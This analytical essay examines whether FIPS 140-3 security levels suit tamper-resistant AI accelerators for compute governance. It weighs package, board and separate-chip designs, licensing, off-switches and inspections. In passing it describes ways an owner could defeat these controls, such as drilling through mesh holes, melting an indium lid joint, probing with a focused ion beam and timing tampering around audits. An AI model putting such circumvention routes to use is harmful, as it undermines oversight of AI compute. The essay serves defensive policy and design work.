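- **Around the package and its cold plate.** The envelope runs over the outside of the cold plate, down the sides and under the substrate. Nearly all the heat leaves in the coolant, so an ordinary plastic mesh can cover the top.
- **Around the whole board.** The envelope encloses the accelerators, cold plates, regulators and everything else on the board.

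An envelope around the sides and under the substrate alone would leave the top open to a drill.

In both arrangements, coolant must cross the envelope. Removing 2,300 W with water that warms by 10 K takes about 3.3 litres per minute, which can flow through a tube with an 8 mm bore. An attacker could drain the tube and push a tool through it, so the designer would need bends, narrow channels or sensors in the cold plate's inner walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer that lets liquid through. Alternatively, they suggest a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. No tube then leads from the outside to the chips, but the enclosure contains a pump that nobody can repair.

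Air cooling would be harder to protect. Removing an H100's 700 W of heat takes about 29 litres of air per second if the air warms by 20 K, but only about one litre of water per minute if the water warms by 10 K. The move to liquid cooling has therefore made a Level 4 enclosure more practical, even though the chips run at much higher power.

### Power and data contacts

An envelope that passes under the package has to let thousands of electrical contacts through. Most of them carry power. A compute die runs at roughly 0.8 volts, so a package drawing 2,300 W needs nearly 2,900 amps. If each contact can safely carry one amp, the package needs about 2,900 contacts to bring the current in and another 2,900 to return it. The same estimate for the H100 gives about 1,750 contacts in total.

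The data connections are fewer. The H100 has 18 NVLink connections to other GPUs, each with two pairs of wires in each direction, for a total of 144 wires. Its PCIe connection to the host has 16 lanes and adds 64 wires.

A thin flat cable like the one leaving the IBM 4758's envelope could not carry 2,900 amps. An accelerator vendor would instead have to build the mesh into the substrate or the board below it, with a hole for every contact.

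Each hole in the mesh is a possible route for a fine drill. An attacker who drilled up through one ground contact would destroy it, but the accelerator would probably keep working because thousands of others share the current. The vendor could use two mesh layers, offset so that each covers the other's holes. The power and data paths would then need sideways steps between the layers, which would add electrical resistance and degrade the fastest signals. This redesign looks difficult but not impossible.

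An envelope around the board avoids most of this problem because the regulators are inside it, so power can cross the boundary at a higher voltage and a much lower current. If the regulators are 90% efficient, each accelerator needs about 2,560 W from outside, which is 51 amps at 50 volts or about 210 amps at 12 volts. A few thick conductors can carry that. The regulators would give off about 250 W of heat per accelerator inside the enclosure, more than three times the upper limit for a whole IBM 4770 card, so they would need liquid cooling too.

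Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's latest board design, Rubin, has no cable connectors and joins its neighbours through fixed board-to-board connectors. This helps a little, because an enclosure with a few fixed openings is easier to protect than one with loose cables leaving in several places.

### Voltage limits and changing loads

Environmental failure protection (EFP) has to tolerate an accelerator's normal swings in temperature and voltage. Temperature is easier to handle because liquid cooling keeps the dies well within a range such as 0 to 105 °C, even as they warm and cool with the workload.

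Voltage is harder because an accelerator's current can change greatly within microseconds. Suppose a Rubin-class chip's current jumps by 1,000 amps when it finishes waiting for data. If the supply path has an effective resistance of 0.05 milliohms, the voltage at the die drops by 50 millivolts. The IBM 4770 stops working when its 5-volt supply falls about 5% below normal. On a 0.8-volt supply, 5% is 40 millivolts, so a routine change in load would trigger a sensor with that threshold.

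The vendor could widen the range or make the sensor ignore very short drops, but either change would make the sensor less useful against deliberate glitches.

Adjustable power settings also make the voltage range harder to set. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 W, and users can choose other limits in software. If the normal voltage differs between settings, a fixed range has to cover all of them. A range that follows the setting could be tighter, but an owner who controlled the software could then shift the range before attacking.

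The most practical solution is probably to give the root of trust its own small power supply. The root of trust draws very little current, and the amount does not depend on the accelerator's workload, so the sensors on its supply can have narrow limits and react quickly. The large supply for the compute circuits can have wider limits. This protects the identity key well, but it does less to protect any rule-enforcing code that runs on the compute circuits.

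Even rare false alarms matter at the scale of a data centre. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, one false shutdown per accelerator every five years would mean more than two every hour, and each could interrupt a training run that uses thousands of other chips. A vendor would almost certainly still choose shutdown over zeroising the keys, because zeroisation at the same false-alarm rate would cause 20,000 accelerators a year to lose their identities.

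### Hardness from the aircraft hold to full load

It is difficult to keep a Level 3 lid hard to remove across the whole declared temperature range because the parts of the package expand by different amounts. Copper expands about 17 millionths of its length per kelvin and silicon about 3 millionths. From −40 °C to 105 °C, a 60 mm copper lid would expand about 0.12 mm more than silicon of the same length.

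That difference is large for a rigid joint. A soft adhesive can absorb the movement, but an attacker can cut or peel it. A hard adhesive resists a blade better, but the strain of repeated heating and cooling could eventually crack the adhesive or the dies.

The substrate expands at nearly the same rate as copper, so the vendor could use a hard adhesive around the rim, where the lid meets the substrate, and a more flexible material above the dies. This combination would survive temperature changes better. But an attacker might cut through the rim and lift the lid off without damaging the dies, so the vendor would also need something that breaks when the lid moves. Hard epoxy around the edges of the dies, anchored to the lid in a few places, might do this.

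According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin's package has a two-part lid and a stiffener that keeps the package from warping. The stiffener should reduce the strain on a hard adhesive, but the joint between the two parts of the lid gives an attacker another edge to pry at.

Liquid metal carries heat from Rubin's lid to its cold plate. An inspector looking for scratches on the lid would have to remove the cold plate and clean off the metal, so any tamper evidence would be more useful on the sides of the package.

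The dies could also be soldered to the lid. Indium, a soft metal sometimes used for this, conducts heat about 400 times better than the plastic film. A layer 0.1 mm thick would raise an H100's temperature by only about 1 K, and it bonds to the silicon across its whole surface. But indium melts at 157 °C. An attacker could switch the accelerator off, heat it past that temperature and lift the lid. The laboratory tests the lid only up to the vendor's declared maximum temperature, so a soldered package might pass at Level 3 and still have this weakness.

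The choice of joint matters even more if CMVP treats the package as a single chip at Level 4, because the coating must then also resist solvents. Indium may then be a poor choice, because gallium can turn it into an alloy that is liquid at room temperature while leaving the silicon largely unharmed. An ordinary epoxy coating over the dies would trap heat much as the plastic film does.

### Power for the sensors

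The Level 4 monitoring rule also applies in storage, so an accelerator in a warehouse needs a battery.

The monitoring circuit needs little energy. If it draws 10 microamps, a common coin cell with a capacity of 225 milliamp-hours would last about two and a half years. Five years would take about 440 milliamp-hours, which a slightly larger cell can supply. A more complicated mesh might need several times as much.

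The battery should go on the board, because most small cells would not last long inside the package at temperatures near 100 °C. The IBM 4770 similarly has its batteries on a separate card. If an owner disconnected the battery, the circuit would only erase the keys. A small capacitor inside the package could keep the circuit running for a minute while a technician changed the battery.

The vendor could avoid needing a battery in transit by installing the identity key after the accelerator reaches the data centre. But nothing would then detect an attacker who opened the package on the way and added a probe. An envelope based on a physically unclonable function (PUF) would reveal that damage without a battery, but CMVP would have to accept one at Level 4.

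### Repairs and failed memory

A sealed package creates few new repair problems. When an HBM stack fails, data centre technicians already replace the whole package or board, because the stack is bonded in place beside the compute dies. Hardening the lid would mainly affect the manufacturer, whose engineers open failed packages to find out what went wrong. They would have to accept that opening a hardened package destroys the evidence, or keep some unhardened samples for this work.

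Chip makers also build in spare capacity so that they can work around defects without opening the package. The full H100 die, for example, has 144 processing units and connections for six HBM stacks, but NVIDIA sells it with 132 units and five stacks in use.

Sealing the whole board is more difficult. The Rubin board carries two accelerators and a Vera processor, whose memory sits in eight removable modules. This memory was not removable on the previous generation, so an envelope around the board would seal in parts that NVIDIA has only recently made easy to replace. The designer could leave the modules outside the envelope, but the processor would then have to encrypt everything it stored in them and check it for changes.

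The cost of sealing grows with the number of accelerators in the enclosure. Suppose that 5% of accelerators fail each year in a way that requires someone to open the enclosure:

| Accelerators in one enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 8 | 87% |
| 72, a full Rubin rack | Almost certain |

The 5% rate is an illustration, and the calculation ignores failures in pumps, regulators and processors. Petrie and Aarne make the same general point and suggest including spare accelerators so the system can keep working after a few fail. They consider this easier in a rack like NVIDIA's, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where a failed chip can disrupt the routes between its neighbours.

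An authorised workshop could also open a failed board, let it zeroise, repair it and install a new identity. That would save the hardware, but the regulator would have to trust the workshop or inspect its work.

### Three designs compared

A vendor could harden the package, put the board in a tamper-responding enclosure, or place a small certified security chip beside an ordinary accelerator. The enclosure offers the most protection, but a hardened package is easier to build and maintain. The security chip could be certified at the highest level of the three while doing the least to enforce a rule.

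| Design | Physical level it could reach | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package as module | 3, or possibly 4 as a single chip | Identity key, HBM and internal wiring, against hand tools | Drilling, manipulated power supplies, side channels and external links |
| Board in a tamper-responding enclosure | 4, but nobody has shown it at this power | Everything on the board, including regulators and firmware flash | Links to other boards, and flaws in software |
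| Separate security chip | 3 or 4 | The chip's own keys and code | The accelerator, its memory and the measurements it sends |

Defining the package as the cryptographic module would suit a vendor that wants to protect an identity key without changing how data centres work. The vendor could ship, cool and replace accelerators much as it does now, but a determined owner could still drill through the lid or tamper with the voltage regulators.

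Data leaving the package would need encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take roughly 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its PCIe traffic about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could reduce the effect on performance. This overhead is modest for a new design, but the vendor would have to build the encryption into the chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding hardware changes to all the leading accelerators might take one to four years.

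A board enclosure would address the main physical weaknesses of the package design. Drilling into it would trigger zeroisation, and the owner could no longer probe the regulators or the wires between the two accelerators. The owner could still measure the power entering the enclosure, although the regulators would smooth out some of the detail. Because the enclosure is added after the chips are finished, it could reach the market sooner than changes to the dies. A server manufacturer could add it under the division of work that AMD describes.

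To make the tamper response disable the accelerators as well as erase their identity keys, a vendor would have to go beyond the FIPS requirements. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that a manufacturer could add to existing designs to send a destructive voltage through the chip. They also describe building a large number of one-time switches into the die to disable it permanently, which would require a new chip design.

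The main doubt about the board enclosure is its reliability. It would hold flowing coolant and two expensive accelerators producing thousands of watts of heat, and a single crack in the mesh could erase the keys for both accelerators. Its security is uncertain too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that hardware for AI governance may have to resist attackers as capable as states. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they cannot estimate the cost per device.

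A separate security chip avoids almost every engineering problem in this comparison. If it gives off 1 W through a 10 by 10 mm area, the plastic sensing film would raise its temperature by only 5 K. It has few contacts, a steady workload and little need for repair, and a vendor could buy one that already has a certificate.

The chip would still sign false measurements from an altered accelerator. Encrypting the HBM would not solve this, because the encryption key would still have to be on the unprotected accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would also use about 11% of an H100's computing power.

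The chip would be more useful if the accelerator's data had to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the wider data centre network, because it handles the traffic directly and other manufacturers can supply a replacement. But in a Rubin rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink without going through that controller. The controller could limit or record what enters and leaves the rack, but an owner could run a large workload inside the rack with little of its data passing through the certified chip.

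## Whether the levels fit the governance of AI chips

The FIPS levels cover only part of the security that AI chip governance needs. A high physical rating is evidence that someone with tools would struggle to extract keys from the chip. It does not show that the chip would stop working after an attack, or that an owner who had broken one chip would find each of the next thousand just as hard to break. Most advocates of hardware governance treat FIPS as a starting point, and some ask for a version adapted to AI hardware.

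### What the proposals ask for

The most demanding design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, open-source processor that checks how the chip is used. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by states. If it detected tampering, it would wipe the secrets on both processors and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

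In their companion report on the engineering, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a certification process similar to FIPS 140-3 could cover the second processor. They don't choose a level, because the protection needed depends on the purpose. They think tamper evidence is enough to verify claims about how a chip has been used, provided that nobody could secretly tamper with a large number of chips. Guaranteeing how a chip will be used requires more, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught can break the seal. The enclosure must then disable the accelerator before the owner gets around the rules.

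O'Gara and colleagues come closest to naming a level. They suggest standards similar to FIPS Levels 3 and 4, with extra requirements for side channels and high-performance hardware, and they suggest routine audits against those standards. They also want researchers to retest existing security components, whose designers had other attackers in mind.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that NIST work with industry to collect the existing standards, including FIPS 140-3, and fill any gaps they find when applying them to AI chips. It does not ask for a perfect enclosure, since one that makes tampering expensive or likely to destroy the chip would still deter people.

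Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also rejects absolute tamper-proofing as the goal. He argues for tamper-evident assurance like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals, cameras and inspectors to check that states have not diverted nuclear material.

In FIPS terms, these targets are far apart. Tamper evidence is a Level 2 requirement, while permanently disabling the chip goes beyond Level 4.

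### Bills and standards in 2026

No bill or procurement rule from 2026 appears to set a FIPS level for AI accelerators. US agencies have a general duty to use validated modules, but that duty does not set a physical security level for AI chips.

The most prominent bill is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips to China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add chip security provisions to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" to reveal illegal diversion. The definition is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits. The text does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. A law in this form would give vendors little immediate reason to harden their packages.

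A later, more relevant step in the amendment would require the department, within two years, to study ways of preventing tampering and estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips at scale. A FIPS certificate could not supply that estimate, because the laboratory reports whether a module passed and does not estimate the cost of defeating it.

In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the bill as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's defence bill. Representative Bill Foster said that NVIDIA staff had privately told him the company could implement the tracking measures, which NVIDIA's trade association had called "potentially infeasible". Foster's account is only about tracking, so it is not evidence that NVIDIA could make its chips resist tampering by their owners.

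The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how AI companies could protect their models from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies. It requires at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between facilities. For accelerators, its overview calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory but doesn't specify a level, perhaps because the draft does so only where buyers can already find certified products. The draft also notes that vendors of current accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist.

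### An owner with time, money and spare chips

FIPS suits the draft by Thiergart and colleagues because the AI company owns the equipment and wants it protected. With a governed accelerator, the owner may instead be the attacker, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that most earlier work on chip security aimed to protect users.

The physical requirements still have some value when the attacker owns the device. A tamper detection envelope responds to drilling, and hard epoxy resists removal, whether the attacker is an owner or a thief. But an accelerator's owner can practise on spares, work undisturbed for months and hire engineers who designed similar chips, while someone who steals an HSM usually has one device and limited time before its customers notice.

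The governance literature assumes attackers with far larger budgets than a FIPS laboratory tries to imitate. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes a secret $1 billion project as the main threat. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. A laboratory that tests a handful of samples with a rotary tool cannot show much about whether a module would resist either attacker.

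The mismatch in operator roles is easier to fix. FIPS 140-3 requires each module to have a "crypto officer" role for management tasks such as initialisation and loading keys. The owner's staff take that role on an ordinary HSM, but the owner of a governed accelerator should not be able to replace the keys that enforce the rules. The standard does not specify which organisation must employ the crypto officer, so the vendor could reserve those functions for the regulator and give the owner a more limited role. The security policy would show how the vendor had divided the roles.

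How much the mismatch matters also depends on what the owner is willing to risk. Petrie and Aarne describe several situations:

- **A company under domestic regulation** would want to avoid detection. It could involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which involved dozens of employees, shows that companies sometimes go further.
- **A state secretly breaking a treaty** could assign hundreds of specialists, but would still have to hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies.
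- **A state openly abandoning a treaty** could put thousands of experts on the problem and would not care about broken seals.

They consider security adequate if circumvention costs more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. Suppose that removing an accelerator's restrictions is worth $30,000 to a company and opening it costs $100,000. A testing laboratory that extracted the key would fail the module, but the company would have no commercial reason to repeat the attack. A state that wanted the accelerators for a weapons programme might pay the $100,000 anyway.

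### Erasing keys and stopping computation

FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for protecting keys and the functions that use them. A regulator may also want the accelerator to stop, or at least to report what it is doing, and erasing its identity key does not by itself make it do either.

Advocates reply that erasing a key can disable a chip that needs a licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that each work on one chip and carry a number, so that the owner cannot reuse them. With a signed request added, the process could go like this:

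1. The accelerator generates a random number and signs it with its identity key.
2. The regulator checks the signature and issues a licence for that accelerator and that number, covering a fixed amount of work.
3. The accelerator checks the licence and counts down as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, it stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

An accelerator without its identity key fails at step 1, so it can work only until its current licence runs out, which could take nearly three months if licences last three months. Shorter licences reduce this time but make more work for the owner, especially at sites with no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way data links, which would let licences into such a site without letting any data out.

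This works well against an owner who triggers the tamper response and then leaves the chip alone. It is weaker against one who continues the attack, because with the package already open, they might alter the counter or the licence-checking circuit so that the chip runs without a licence.

O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest erasing a key that the accelerator needs to start. That helps only if the owner cannot get the same startup code elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne warn that if erasure only locks the firmware, one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak a readable copy that works on every chip. Blowing fuses across the die would be harder to reverse. A regulator would have to specify any of these measures separately.

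To make silence useful for reporting, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate those that stop. But ordinary breakdowns would also stop the signal. If 5% of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, about 14 would go silent every day, and an owner could hide a few attacks among them.

### Off-switches spread across the die

Petrie's off-switch proposal relies much less on an enclosure. He would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the compute die, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as directing data left or right. Each block generates its own random number and allows a set number of operations once it receives a matching licence. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

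An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The main version of the block checks licences with a public key built into the wiring, while the licence issuer keeps the matching private key. The block stores no secret, so imaging the whole chip would not help someone forge a licence. To bypass the check, they would have to edit thousands of tiny circuits, and Petrie notes that the features on current chips are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve. He lists enclosures as only one of several defences against this kind of editing.

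A FIPS physical rating would be a poor measure of this design. The chip would hold no private key for tamper response to erase, and its public key could not be erased because it is part of the wiring. A chip with these blocks might be rated only Level 1 for physical security and still be harder to misuse in large numbers than a Level 4 accelerator with one licence check. FIPS would be a better fit for the licence issuer, whose private keys Petrie recommends keeping in certified HSMs.

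The off-switch also does less than flexHEG, because it can stop an unlicensed chip but cannot show what a licensed chip has computed. Nobody has published tests of a chip with thousands of these blocks, so the case for the off-switch rests on Petrie's analysis.

### Inspections

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone other than the owner inspects the chips. Advocates say the parties can agree to inspections. Breaking a rule on a useful scale would usually take many chips, so inspectors need to check only a sample.

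The arithmetic supports this for large violations. If an inspector picks 300 accelerators at random from 100,000 and always recognises tampering, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

| Altered accelerators | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost certain |

A sample this size would probably expose an owner who was freeing accelerators for a large training run, but miss an owner who had opened ten of them to look for a software flaw or a shared key. Petrie and Aarne add that an owner might report a few altered chips as lost, so inspectors would need to limit how many could go missing without an explanation.

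Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. Owners who know the date can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is practical and seems right. It would apply equally to inspections of the seals on a Level 2 accelerator.

FIPS certifies that a seal or coating shows damage under a laboratory's attacks. It does not cover who inspects, how often, or whether the host can refuse entry. Petrie and Aarne think adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take about 2 to 10 person-years. They warn that people have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in arms control. They would therefore want an independent team to attack the whole arrangement, including the maintenance procedures that an owner might use to disguise tampering.

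### One broken chip or many

A physical rating applies to each chip separately. What an attacker gains from compromising one chip depends on the keys inside it and on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing confidential data may require compromising only one device, while evading a licensing system might require compromising thousands or millions.

If every accelerator has its own identity key, extracting one lets the owner forge reports from that accelerator only. To hide 10,000 accelerators, the owner would have to repeat the extraction 10,000 times. But if a whole product line shares a secret key for authenticating licences, one extraction could let the owner forge licences for every accelerator in the line. An owner who obtained the firmware's decryption key could also read the firmware and look for flaws to exploit on every chip.

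Unique keys do not completely contain the damage from a break-in. In the encrypted network that Petrie and Aarne propose, each accelerator uses one session key for everything it sends and shares that key with all its recipients. Someone who broke into one accelerator could therefore read or fake messages from every accelerator that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne chose this design because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, and they suggest occasionally signing with the private identity key to expose fakes.

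Two accelerators with the same FIPS level could differ completely in these respects. A regulator can learn something from the security policy, which lists a module's keys and where they come from. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest using a variety of chip designs and replacing them regularly, so that a successful attack does not work on every chip or for long.

### A standard that rivals could both use

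The best argument for using FIPS despite these mismatches is that it already exists. With a shared standard, the parties can at least agree on what the laboratory should try and what counts as a failure, instead of each having to judge the other's private claims about its enclosure. CNAS similarly argues that, in domestic policy, a common reference point would let regulators write one requirement for many vendors.

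This argument is more convincing for the requirements than for the certificates. A Chinese regulator would have obvious reasons not to rely on CMVP certificates. But China has a national standard for cryptographic modules that is based on the same ISO requirements and also has four levels. Each side could therefore have its own laboratory test the same accelerator against similar rules and compare the results.

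A shared test would still leave a serious problem, because an enclosure could pass every test in both laboratories and still have a deliberate weakness. Petrie and Aarne point out that states may help design or manufacture the hardware, and could make an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack that only they know about.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

Other certification schemes rate how hard an attack is, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. Common Criteria evaluators call this difficulty "attack potential". For smart cards and similar chips, they score each attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another device, with more points for a harder attack. A chip can earn the highest grade only if the evaluators find no practical attack that scores below 31.

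Suppose that an owner opens an accelerator package and uses a focused ion beam to tap the wires inside the root of trust. A plausible score would be:

| Factor | Discovering the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields: 7 | One expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Accelerators used | 10 to 29: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
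| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Practice chips with known keys | Freely available: 0 | Not scored |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

The total is 34, enough for the highest grade if no easier attack exists. A software flaw might score only 13, which is too low for any rating. Finding it might take an expert more than a month with ordinary equipment, for 11 points, and repeating it might take a beginner a few minutes on an ordinary computer, for 2 more.

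For a regulator, the second column matters more, because the owner has to discover an attack only once. At a week per chip, opening 10,000 accelerators with the ion beam would take 50 machines about four years, while the software flaw could unlock all 10,000 in an afternoon.

The points system has its own weaknesses. The longest period on the scale is "over a month", so five weeks of research score the same as five years. An attack that needs more than 100 samples at each stage earns 9 extra points, although an owner of 100,000 accelerators could easily spare that many. Evaluators can also score only the attacks they think of, which is why the flaw in Infineon's chips went undetected through about 80 evaluations. A regulator would learn more from the separate scores than from the total.

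Common Criteria is already used to evaluate a device that must resist tampering by its owner. Lorries in the European Union carry digital tachographs, which record drivers' hours, and both drivers and haulage companies can gain by falsifying the records. EU rules require the recording unit to pass a Common Criteria evaluation of its resistance to attackers with high attack potential.

The payment card industry uses a similar points system for HSMs and payment terminals. Its terminal rules have required that defeating the tamper protection score at least 26 points, with at least 13 of them for carrying out the attack. The 13-point minimum is particularly useful for AI governance because a device fails if an attack is easy to repeat, even if it was hard to discover.

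The industry also approves some HSMs only for controlled environments, such as a guarded data centre, and others for use anywhere. A bank can reasonably count its own locked server room as controlled, but a regulator worried about an AI company would have to treat that company's server room as uncontrolled, even if it is just as well guarded.
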